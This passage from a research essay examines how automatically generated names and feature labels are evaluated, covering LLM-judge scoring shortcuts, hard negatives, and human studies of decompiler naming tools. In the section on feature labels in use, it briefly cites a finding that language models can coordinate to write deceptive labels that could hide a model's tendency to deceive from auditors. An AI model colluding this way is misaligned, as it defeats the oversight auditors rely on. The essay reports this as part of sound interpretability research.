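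GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each dictionary, then used each label to sort 50 activating passages from 50 random non-activating ones. Ordinary features scored 0.90 on average, and features whose directions could move a little scored 0.88. The label "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which came from the restricted dictionaries, would suit feature 20817 quite well.

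The near-match is less damaging to dictionaries than it looks, because it comes from a mild restriction. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Training could also change the encoder freely in this version, and label scores depend on when a feature is active, so it isn't surprising that these features are easy to label. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

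Still, directions kept this close to random scored 0.88 on average, which is a good reason not to treat 0.90 as proof that an ordinary dictionary has found the model's own directions. A test with known answers supports the same caution. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found mainly the most frequently active directions, so a rare feature such as 20817 would be among the most likely to be missed.

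Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, and explicitly not as a verdict against dictionaries.

### Answering without reading the label

A judge can also do well on a test because of how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples are 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them the strongest token is in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked is a rule that uses neither the label nor the text. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

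If the middle token is marked in a fraction $p$ of the correct examples and a fraction $q$ of the incorrect ones, the rule's balanced accuracy is ½(p + 1 − q). With $p$ at 0.96 and $q$ at 0, it is 0.98. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, it is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A test designer can therefore remove the clue by placing marks in incorrect examples with the same frequencies as in correct ones. Chen derives this remedy but hasn't built a test with it.

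The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in incorrect examples are placed at random instead, the rule's score falls to 0.880, and it beats the judges on only about half of the runs. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it still scores 0.969 because incorrect examples have more marks on average.

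The current version of the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues released always marks the same position in incorrect examples, which Chen identified as another clue. The pipeline also reuses a random seed, so 10 of the 50 passages used to test each feature's label were also given to the explainer to write it. A larger leak of the same kind inflated DIRTY's scores for variable names.

OpenAI's simulation data lists each neuron's five top excerpts before the others. On 400 neurons, a rule that uses only this order, predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels. GPT-4 couldn't see the order, so its score didn't benefit from it. But the comparison shows that a judge can get much of a simulation score by recognizing roughly which excerpts are active, without knowing which words in them matter.

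These clues would do the most harm if they changed which features or labels rank highest. Chen didn't find such a change when testing for it with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text. Across 49 features, Jev's simulation scores on the centred windows and on windows cut at random had a rank correlation of 0.73. The language models used as judges also rarely followed the middle-token clue when it was wrong, though each was tested on only 16 such cases.

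Labels carry information too. On the randomly cut windows, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Scoring higher than both a shuffled label and the best rule that ignores labels is therefore a meaningful test of a label. A score of 0.84 is much harder to interpret without those two comparisons.

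### Harder negatives

Random passages are easy to rule out because most have nothing to do with the feature. A judge given almost any label for feature 20817 will reject a sentence about cake batter. Hard negatives are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, such as "The shop opens at nine on Mondays". A researcher can look for them among passages that activate another feature with a similar direction but not the feature being labeled.

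The choice can reverse the order of two labels, as these invented figures for feature 20817 show.

| Label | Recall | False alarms, random passages | Balanced accuracy | False alarms, hard negatives | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "words about time" | 100% | 10% | 0.95 | 90% | 0.55 |
| "deadlines and expiry dates" | 80% | 1% | 0.90 | 20% | 0.80 |

With random passages, the vague label scores higher because it never misses an activating passage and its false alarms lower its score only slightly. With hard negatives, it scores barely better than guessing. In ordinary text, the vague label's precision would be about 1%, compared with 7% for the specific label.

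An explainer scores even lower when it reports that it found no clear pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues instruct theirs, "If the pattern is unclear, say so honestly". But a judge can't use the label "no clear pattern" to sort passages, so that answer scores no better than chance, while a guess at a broad theme will usually score higher. A naming tool also gets no credit for leaving `v3` in place, but it gets none for guessing `data` either.

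Hard negatives can also expose absorption. The sentence "The passport expires in May" fits the label of feature 20817, but it won't activate the feature if a passport feature has absorbed such cases. Random sampling would seldom produce a sentence like this, but a search for passages that activate similar features might well find one.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly written passages that ought to activate them. Eight of the features it studied had label scores above 0.9, but none of the new passages activated them. For three of the eight, the problem may be that the passages began immediately with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. Other features responded to at least 80% of the new passages but had label scores of 0.6 or lower, and these still tended to look interpretable to the researchers. A cutoff on the label score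 would discard these features and keep the eight that did not respond.

A test made only of hard negatives would have its own bias. It would measure how well a label separates a feature from its neighbours, but not how often the label would be wrong in ordinary text, where such close cases are rare. The neighbours also depend on the dictionary, so the test could be harder for the same label in a larger dictionary. Researchers still need a large random sample to estimate precision.

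### Using a score as a cutoff

Some systems already use label scores to decide which features to use. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text from dictionary features and, in one version, kept only those whose labels scored above 0.7. They call this a simulation score, but it differs from OpenAI's. Their judge sorts 50 documents into levels by how strongly each should activate the feature, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels. A cutoff of 0.7 on one of these scores therefore can't be applied to the other.

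The cutoff had little effect on accuracy. For one version of the detector, F1 on a test set of unfamiliar texts was 92.2% both with and without it. Applying it is a sensible use of label scores because it removes labels that plainly fail to predict their features. But someone checking why the detector flagged a student's essay needs to know how often documents that activate a feature have the property its label describes, and a rank correlation doesn't give that rate.

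## Whether names and labels help the people who rely on them

A recovered name can match the programmer's exactly, or a feature label can score 0.9 for detection, and still not help the reader. Analysts want names to help them understand a program sooner and make fewer mistakes, so a direct way to judge a naming tool is to compare how well one group of people does with its names and another does without them. Yang, Grandel and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on DIRTY, which predicts names and types together, in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025).

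The study's 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some experience of reverse engineering. Each participant was shown four functions from open-source projects and asked two questions about each, such as what the function can return or which argument serves a certain purpose. For each function, each participant was randomly assigned either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types.

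DIRTY had no statistically significant effect on correctness or speed. The estimated effect on the log odds of a correct answer was −0.074, with a standard error of 0.227. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly without DIRTY, the 95% interval for their chance with it is about 37% to 59%. Participants with DIRTY took an estimated 26 seconds longer per question, with a 95% interval from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower. DIRTY is therefore unlikely to save much time on questions like these, but it could still moderately improve or reduce correctness.

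The averages hide differences between the functions:

| Function | What it does | Results with DIRTY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `buffer_append_path_len` | Joins two file paths with one separator | More correct answers in about the same time |
| `twos_complement` | Copies a buffer, negating it on request | More correct answers, and faster, but many participants rated the types as a hindrance |
| `array_extract_element_klen` | Finds an array element by its key | Correct answers to one question took over three and a half minutes longer |
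| `postorder` | Calls a function on every node of a tree | Nearly half the answers to one question were wrong |

In the array function, DIRTY named a variable `ret` even though the function never returns it. Yang and colleagues suspect that this made participants search for every return statement.

Participants showed no clear preference for DIRTY's types (p = 0.27), but they strongly preferred its variable names to the placeholders, even when a name didn't fit what the variable did. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people what they like. For example, *ALT4Decompile* (2025) had 12 participants vote for the output with the most helpful variable names, and *FidelityGPT* (2025) had 15 rate raw and repaired decompiler output. Ratings can be high even for names that depend little on the code. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, destroying the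 flow of data through the code changed the measured improvement in names by only 0.001, and readability ratings from a language model stayed near the maximum.

### Two swapped arguments

The `postorder` function takes a tree, a function to call on each node, and some extra information to pass along. Yang and colleagues asked participants to match these descriptions to the three arguments. The important line looked like this in the two versions:

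```c
v5  = a2(a3, a1);      // plain Hex-Rays output
ret = (e)(cmp, t);     // with DIRTY's names
```

DIRTY reasonably named the tree `t`, but it gave the name `cmp` and the type of a comparison function to the wrong argument. The code calls `e` as a function and only passes `cmp` along. Almost everyone with the plain output answered correctly, but nearly half of those with DIRTY's version did not (p = 0.011).

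Participants who saw DIRTY's version and answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each argument. One pointed out that the call requires `e` to be a function, whatever the declared types. Those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the names and types, which one called "very intuitive".

The names may not have caused all the harm. In the plain output, Hex-Rays had already declared `a2` as a pointer to a function, but DIRTY replaced this type with `void *`, which can hold an address of any kind. Participants therefore received a wrong guess and lost a correct type, so the case doesn't show how much harm the name `cmp` would have done by itself.

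Across all four functions, participants who answered incorrectly trusted DIRTY's suggestions more, as measured by how helpful they rated its types (p = 0.025). The correlation between these ratings and correctness was weak, at about 0.10, and ratings of variable names had no significant correlation with correctness. The result fits the explanations participants gave for `postorder`, but it doesn't establish that trust caused the errors.

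### Similarity to the original names

Yang and colleagues also checked whether people did better when DIRTY's names and types were closer to the originals. These are some of the correlations, using only answers from people who saw DIRTY's output:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard (shared character sequences) | 0.52 | −0.22 |
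| BLEU, codeBLEU and VarCLR (the same for each) | 0.26 | 0.08, not significant |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning) | 0.01, not significant | 0.23 |
| Programmers' ratings of the variable names | 0.26 | −0.12 |

Names closer to the originals correlated with people being slower and, on two measures, less accurate, but these correlations are poor evidence that accurate names do harm. Each automatic measure gives a function only one score, so its correlations depend entirely on how it ranks four functions. BLEU, codeBLEU and VarCLR evidently rank them in the same order, which would explain their identical results. If DIRTY happened to do best on the hardest function, similarity would seem to slow people down even if the names helped. The correlations also don't support the usual assumption that a higher similarity score means a more useful tool.

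Yang and colleagues warn that they used only four functions, each short enough to fit on one screen, and that their participants were self-selected. No group saw the original names or names written by people, so the experiment tests DIRTY's names, which are often wrong on unfamiliar code, and can't show how much good names would help. The published listings also keep each function's own name in both versions. If participants saw those names too, they had less to learn from the variable names.

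### Reverse engineers working with language models

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two whole programs of 26 functions each and asked them to explain how to obtain a secret stored in each. Participants could use language models on one program, chosen at random, but not on the other. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could summarize functions, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions.

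With a language model's help, novices roughly doubled their rate of understanding, which Basque and colleagues measured as points for a written explanation divided by minutes spent. This brought them to about the same rate as experts, who didn't improve significantly. In *StackSight* (2024), 15 participants gave at least 20% more correct answers about WebAssembly, a binary format for web browsers, when a language model had rewritten the code. But neither study isolates the effect of names. Only about 40% of the requests in Basque and colleagues' study were for function or variable names, and summaries were the most popular feature.

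In that study, participants who created more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand more, but the number a model created directly showed no such relationship. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is part of understanding a function, because the analyst has to commit to a hypothesis about it. This is plausible, but people who already understand a program can also name more of it. To tell these explanations apart, a study would need to randomly assign participants to write names themselves or get them from a model.

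Participants commonly asked a model to summarize a function and then renamed it by hand, a sequence that fits both explanations. It occurred 154 times and was associated with a higher rate of understanding.

Models correctly named 85% of functions that implement published algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, compared with 66% for people. On other functions, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, but the difference was not significant. An analyst might therefore accept a model's name for a standard algorithm after a quick check and spend more time on the program's own logic.

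Models also misled some participants. Three reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill past the end of the memory set aside for it, after a model had suggested there was one. Overall, however, 10 of the write-ups done with a model's help and 10 of those done without it contained a misunderstanding.

### When a language model reads the names

Language models now also read decompiled code on their own. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave Basque and colleagues' two programs to nine models that could operate IDA. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored about as well as the ten best human participants on understanding both programs, within a margin of one point out of seven.

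In a second experiment, the models received a function's original source code whenever they asked for decompiled code. Their average scores rose by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. Source code restores types and structure as well as names, so the gains can't be due to names alone. The three commercial models showed no significant gain as a group, but two of them had already scored 6.6 and 6.8 out of 7 on the first program and could hardly improve. Doria and colleagues also found that models requested less code when it was easier to understand, yet understood the programs no less well. Good names may therefore do more to reduce how much code a strong model reads than to change its conclusions.

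Bad names can affect models too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. The paper also cites an experiment on older code models in which misleading names did more damage than random strings. If an analyst asks a model to check a listing that already contains a bad name, the model may repeat the mistake and give an explanation for it.

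### Feature labels in use

An auditor who wants to know whether a language model has a hidden tendency to deceive can't read the passages for every feature in a dictionary, so searching the labels is an obvious place to start. A wrong label can then cause the auditor to miss the relevant feature, much as a false library match can cause a reverse engineer to miss a function. Some wrong labels may also be deliberate. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels.

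DECODE helps researchers find faulty labels before relying on them. It shows a feature's passages with labels from three explainers and the scores for each label. The user decides whether the labels fit, whether they miss a pattern in spelling or context, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. A classifier then extends the user's decisions to the remaining features.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. After the classifier finished, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained and 43% to 46% as having no coherent pattern. These totals are uncertain because each researcher personally settled only about 100 features, and the classifier was much less accurate than they were.

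The experts' inspection caught failures that scores missed. Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference answers for 233 features, which one of them had prepared with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Of the features without a coherent pattern, a rule based only on scores and similar measurements identified 10% and classed 58% as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. The reference answers come from one person's reading of the same evidence, so they are a standard for comparison rather than ground truth.

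Readers may need to see a feature's label alongside those of neighbouring features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the arbitrary division only by reading the passages for both features together.

Labels also affected how people read the passages. One expert read the labels first, looked in the passages for the idea of "missing", and rejected that label after finding few matches. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same person reversed two other decisions in this way, while the two experts who studied the passages first did not. Rejecting a correct label after reading it too narrowly is the opposite of the mistake in `postorder`, where people accepted wrong names.

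The study had three experts and no control group, so it is only weak evidence of how labels affect judgement. The experts had both labels and passages, so the study can't separate their effects. A successful audit with labeled features would leave the same question open. Researchers could test this by hiding a known behaviour in a model and randomly assigning auditors to receive labels alone, passages alone, or both. If auditors with only passages did as well as those with both, the labels would have added little beyond a way to search.

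### Showing where a name came from

The mistakes in `postorder` suggest a simple precaution. A tool can show which parts of a listing it deduced and which it predicted, and it can refuse to let a prediction replace a deduction. For `sub_401136`, the result might look like this:

```c
__int64 __fastcall sub_401136(   // function not yet named
    __int64 buf,                 // address: deduced from the read at buf + i
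                                 // name: predicted
    unsigned __int64 len,        // loop limit: deduced
                                 // name: predicted
    char a3)                     // no name: target, delimiter and newline all fit
```

The label for feature 20817 could have a similar note, such as "written by an explainer from four top passages, not tested on passports". DECODE does a simple version of this for its diagnoses, showing decisions a person has confirmed in solid colour and the system's suggestions in stripes.

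A general warning that generated names might be wrong is unlikely to be enough, because Yang and colleagues observed that people often relied on the names even when they knew this. A note about a particular line gives the reader something to check, though their experiment didn't test such notes.

Kim and colleagues also recommend that tools make users examine the passages before showing them the labels, but DECODE's own first screen puts the best-scoring label above the passages. An equivalent tool for programs would show an analyst the line that calls `e` before suggesting that `cmp` is the function.

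Some names are too doubtful to show at all. Suppose a correct name saves the reader $s$ seconds and a wrong one costs $c$ seconds. A name with probability $p$ of being right saves time on average only if

$$p > \frac{c}{s+c}$$

If a correct name saves 30 seconds and a wrong one wastes 210, the tool should show only names that are at least 87.5% likely to be right. This rule works only if the tool's probabilities are calibrated. In the earlier VarBERT example, `len` would meet the threshold only if `size` and `n` also counted as correct.

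Leaving blanks also has a drawback, because Yang and colleagues' participants preferred some name to none. DECODE lets users mark a feature "Unsure", but its classifier later assigns most of these features a category. A tool that follows the rule above would keep `a3` and feature 20817's number on the screen until someone had better evidence, even if users found it less pleasant to read.
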